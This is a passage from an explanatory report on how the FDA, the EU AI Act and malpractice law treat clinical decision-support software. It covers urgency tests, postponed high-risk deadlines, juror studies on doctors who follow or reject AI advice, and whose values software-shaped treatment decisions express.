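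The legal distinction therefore doesn't depend on whether software warns about treatments or prescribes them. The next table sorts some of the FDA's other examples by the kind of advice the software gives.

| Software | Form of advice | Position under the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Warns against certain beta-blockers for a patient with asthma | Treatment warning | Can be exempt |
| Lists several drip fluids, based on daily blood tests | Options | Can be exempt |
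| Raises an alarm for possible sepsis or stroke | Descriptive flag | Device |
| Says whether to start a drug for a suspected stroke, based on a radiologist's score | Prescriptive recommendation | Device |

The agency regulates sepsis alarms, even though they don't prescribe treatment, because they give a specific diagnostic output for an urgent decision. A warning about asthma or an allergy can be exempt if it relies on drug labelling or other accepted sources, which a doctor can check. Warnings from Dead-end Discovery would probably not be exempt, because they concern urgent treatment and come from the program's own estimates. It is less clear whether an ordinary allergy warning is still exempt when it appears on an order for a patient in shock.

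Classifying a program as a device doesn't ban it. A company can sell exempt software without convincing the agency that patients do better with it, so an exemption doesn't show that the software's advice is good.

### Is urgency the right test?

The FDA doesn't define "time-critical", and Covington complains that this leaves companies uncertain. The 24-hour figure appears only in an example. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) adds that the agency gives no test for deciding when only one option is appropriate. Two experienced doctors might disagree about whether any single dose of fluid is the only appropriate one for the man with pneumonia.

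The test also depends on what the company intends the software to do. A company might design an antibiotic program for routine ward rounds, but a doctor could use it for a patient in septic shock.

The FDA argues that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently. Another law firm, Cooley, objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that the agency supports this with a single aeronautics paper from 2004, although doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work.

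Newer experiments partly support the agency's view of time pressure. People under time pressure followed more of the poor advice about imaginary aliens, but pathology experts didn't switch from right answers to wrong ones more often.

The agency makes a stronger case that hurried clinicians can't review the basis for advice. Even for non-urgent antibiotic decisions, clinicians rarely opened the explanations. But this finding also weakens the case for exempting non-urgent software, since doctors with time to check the advice may not do so.

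### Emergency software under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts strict duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including the triage of emergency patients. Annex I lists product laws, including those on medical devices, and the law firm Taylor Wessing explains that a medical device with AI is high-risk if those laws require an independent body to assess it. This covers most such devices, including decision-support software, though some that manufacturers can certify themselves may fall outside.

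Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties in 2026, and the new dates depend on how the software qualifies.

| Software | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Emergency triage software that isn't certified as a medical device | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical-device software that needs independent assessment | 2 August 2028 |

MedDeviceGuide, a trade website, places uncertified triage programs in the group with the earlier deadline. Two hospitals could therefore use similar triage programs with deadlines eight months apart if only one program is a certified device.

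One duty is human oversight. Developers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override its output. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The law firm Steptoe reports that the postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which contain these duties.

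A doctor with 20 seconds to choose a dose may be free to override the software but have no good way to know whether she should. Developers also lack an agreed way to show that oversight works. By October 2026, only one of the planned technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it concerned quality management, according to the European Parliament's updated briefing *AI Act* (2025).

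Medical-device law already applies to certified software, so the delay doesn't leave it unregulated. Taylor Wessing notes that the European Commission has also proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent. If lawmakers agree, the duties that begin in August 2028 could be narrower than now planned.

### Who gets the blame when a patient comes to harm?

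To win a malpractice case in the United States or Germany, a patient generally has to show that the doctor breached a duty of care and that the breach caused the injury. American juries usually weigh the testimony of experts hired by each side, while German courts rely heavily on experts they appoint.

AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* describes an early legal analysis, which concluded that doctors would be liable only if they departed from standard care and an injury resulted. On this view, doctors are safest using AI to confirm what they would have done anyway.

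*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested whether potential jurors think this way. About 2,000 American adults judged a doctor treating ovarian cancer. The software recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation. The patient was harmed in every version. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with American and German adults and with German physicians.

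The table shows how far participants agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

| Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard advice | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected standard advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted non-standard advice | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
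| Rejected non-standard advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

Every group gave its lowest rating to the doctor who rejected advice to give standard care. But giving standard care against the software's advice did not clearly protect a doctor either. In 2020, participants rated a doctor who did this lower than one who accepted the advice to give a non-standard dose. In the later samples the difference was small and could have been due to chance, although among German physicians the 95% interval included a gap of up to 0.75 points in favour of accepting the advice.

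These ratings aren't verdicts, and the participants heard no expert witnesses. The cancer patient's doctor was also in no hurry, and Tacconelli and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure could change people's judgements. Jurors might forgive a doctor who had no time to read a recommendation, or they might blame her more for ignoring a red alarm.

The results also don't mean that a doctor lowers her legal risk by following advice she thinks is dangerous. Tobia and colleagues point out that the risk depends on two things:

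risk of liability = chance of harm × chance of being held liable if harm occurs

Suppose following the software's advice has a 30% chance of harming the patient, and a jury would hold the doctor liable for that harm 40% of the time. Her risk of being held liable is 12%. If rejecting the advice has a 10% chance of causing harm, her risk is 6%, even if a jury would hold her liable for that harm 60% of the time.

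Jurors may judge a clinician more harshly for missing a problem that software detected. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. The figures below come from AZmed, a company that sells radiology software. 72.9% of participants held the radiologist liable for missing a brain bleed that AI had detected, compared with 50.0% if AI had missed it too. The 72.9% fell to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the software's positive findings were false alarms.

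Doctors override many treatment warnings, often with good reason. A jury that heard about one correct warning a doctor overrode, but not about all the false alarms, could easily think the doctor had been careless. Hospitals should therefore keep records of how often their warnings are wrong.

Whether a doctor assesses a case before seeing the AI result may also affect whether jurors hold the doctor responsible. Penn State describes a 2026 experiment in which mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. They were more likely to side with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI result, than if the radiologist had read it both before and after. In an interview with AJMC (2026), the researcher Michael Bernstein acknowledged that a second reading takes more time. In an emergency, stating a plan aloud before looking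 at the software would take only seconds, but nobody has tested whether jurors would count this in the doctor's favor.

Doctors can also face lawsuits for following software. *Malpractice Claims Involving AI Tools Are Emerging* describes a review of 51 cases in which patients blamed AI or other software for physical injuries. Some patients argued that the physician should have ignored a wrong recommendation. Most of the cases involved defective or malfunctioning software, including software that hospitals had failed to update, so responsibility doesn't always rest with the clinician. But these were allegations, and Neel Guha, one of the reviewers, says it is still unclear how courts will divide liability when AI is involved.

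### Whose judgement does the decision express?

A doctor can be legally responsible for a decision that doesn't reflect her own values. Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, separates three questions that people often treat as one: who is to blame, who can justify the decision, and whose value judgements it expresses. He argues that software creates a gap in the third when the values it relies on strongly influence the decision and the user hasn't endorsed them.

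His main example is a recruiter who follows a program's ranking of job candidates without knowing how it weighs experience against diversity. Even if the program makes no factual mistakes and its priorities happen to match her values, the choice is less hers than it would have been if she had understood and accepted those priorities.

Prescriptive recommendations raise this problem most directly, because they depend on a goal and a way of weighing side effects. The AI Clinician's reward depended only on survival, so a patient who survived with permanent kidney failure counted the same as one who recovered fully. A doctor who follows its recommended dose acts on that judgement, even if she doesn't know about it.

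One option is to let software describe the patient and leave the choice of treatment to the doctor. Zeiser agrees that this helps but argues that descriptions contain value judgements too. Developers decide what to measure, which patients to include in the data and what counts as fair performance across groups. A hospital that sets a sepsis alarm to catch 60% of cases has decided to miss the other 40% in return for fewer false alarms. A more cautious doctor might have accepted more false alarms to catch more cases.

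The difference is one of degree, as Zeiser also suggests. After a sepsis alarm, the man's doctor can still decide how much risk to his lungs is acceptable. A recommended dose already includes that judgement, and a warning against another litre of fluid includes part of it. She would have to disagree with the software to apply her own judgement, possibly within seconds.

Zeiser proposes making the values clear enough for users to endorse, or letting users adjust them. Neither is realistic while a patient is in shock, so a hospital would have to do one or the other beforehand, for example by asking its intensive care doctors to agree on the alarm threshold and on how heavily kidney failure should count against a treatment. That still wouldn't settle what to do for a patient who has told his family that he would rather die than live on dialysis.
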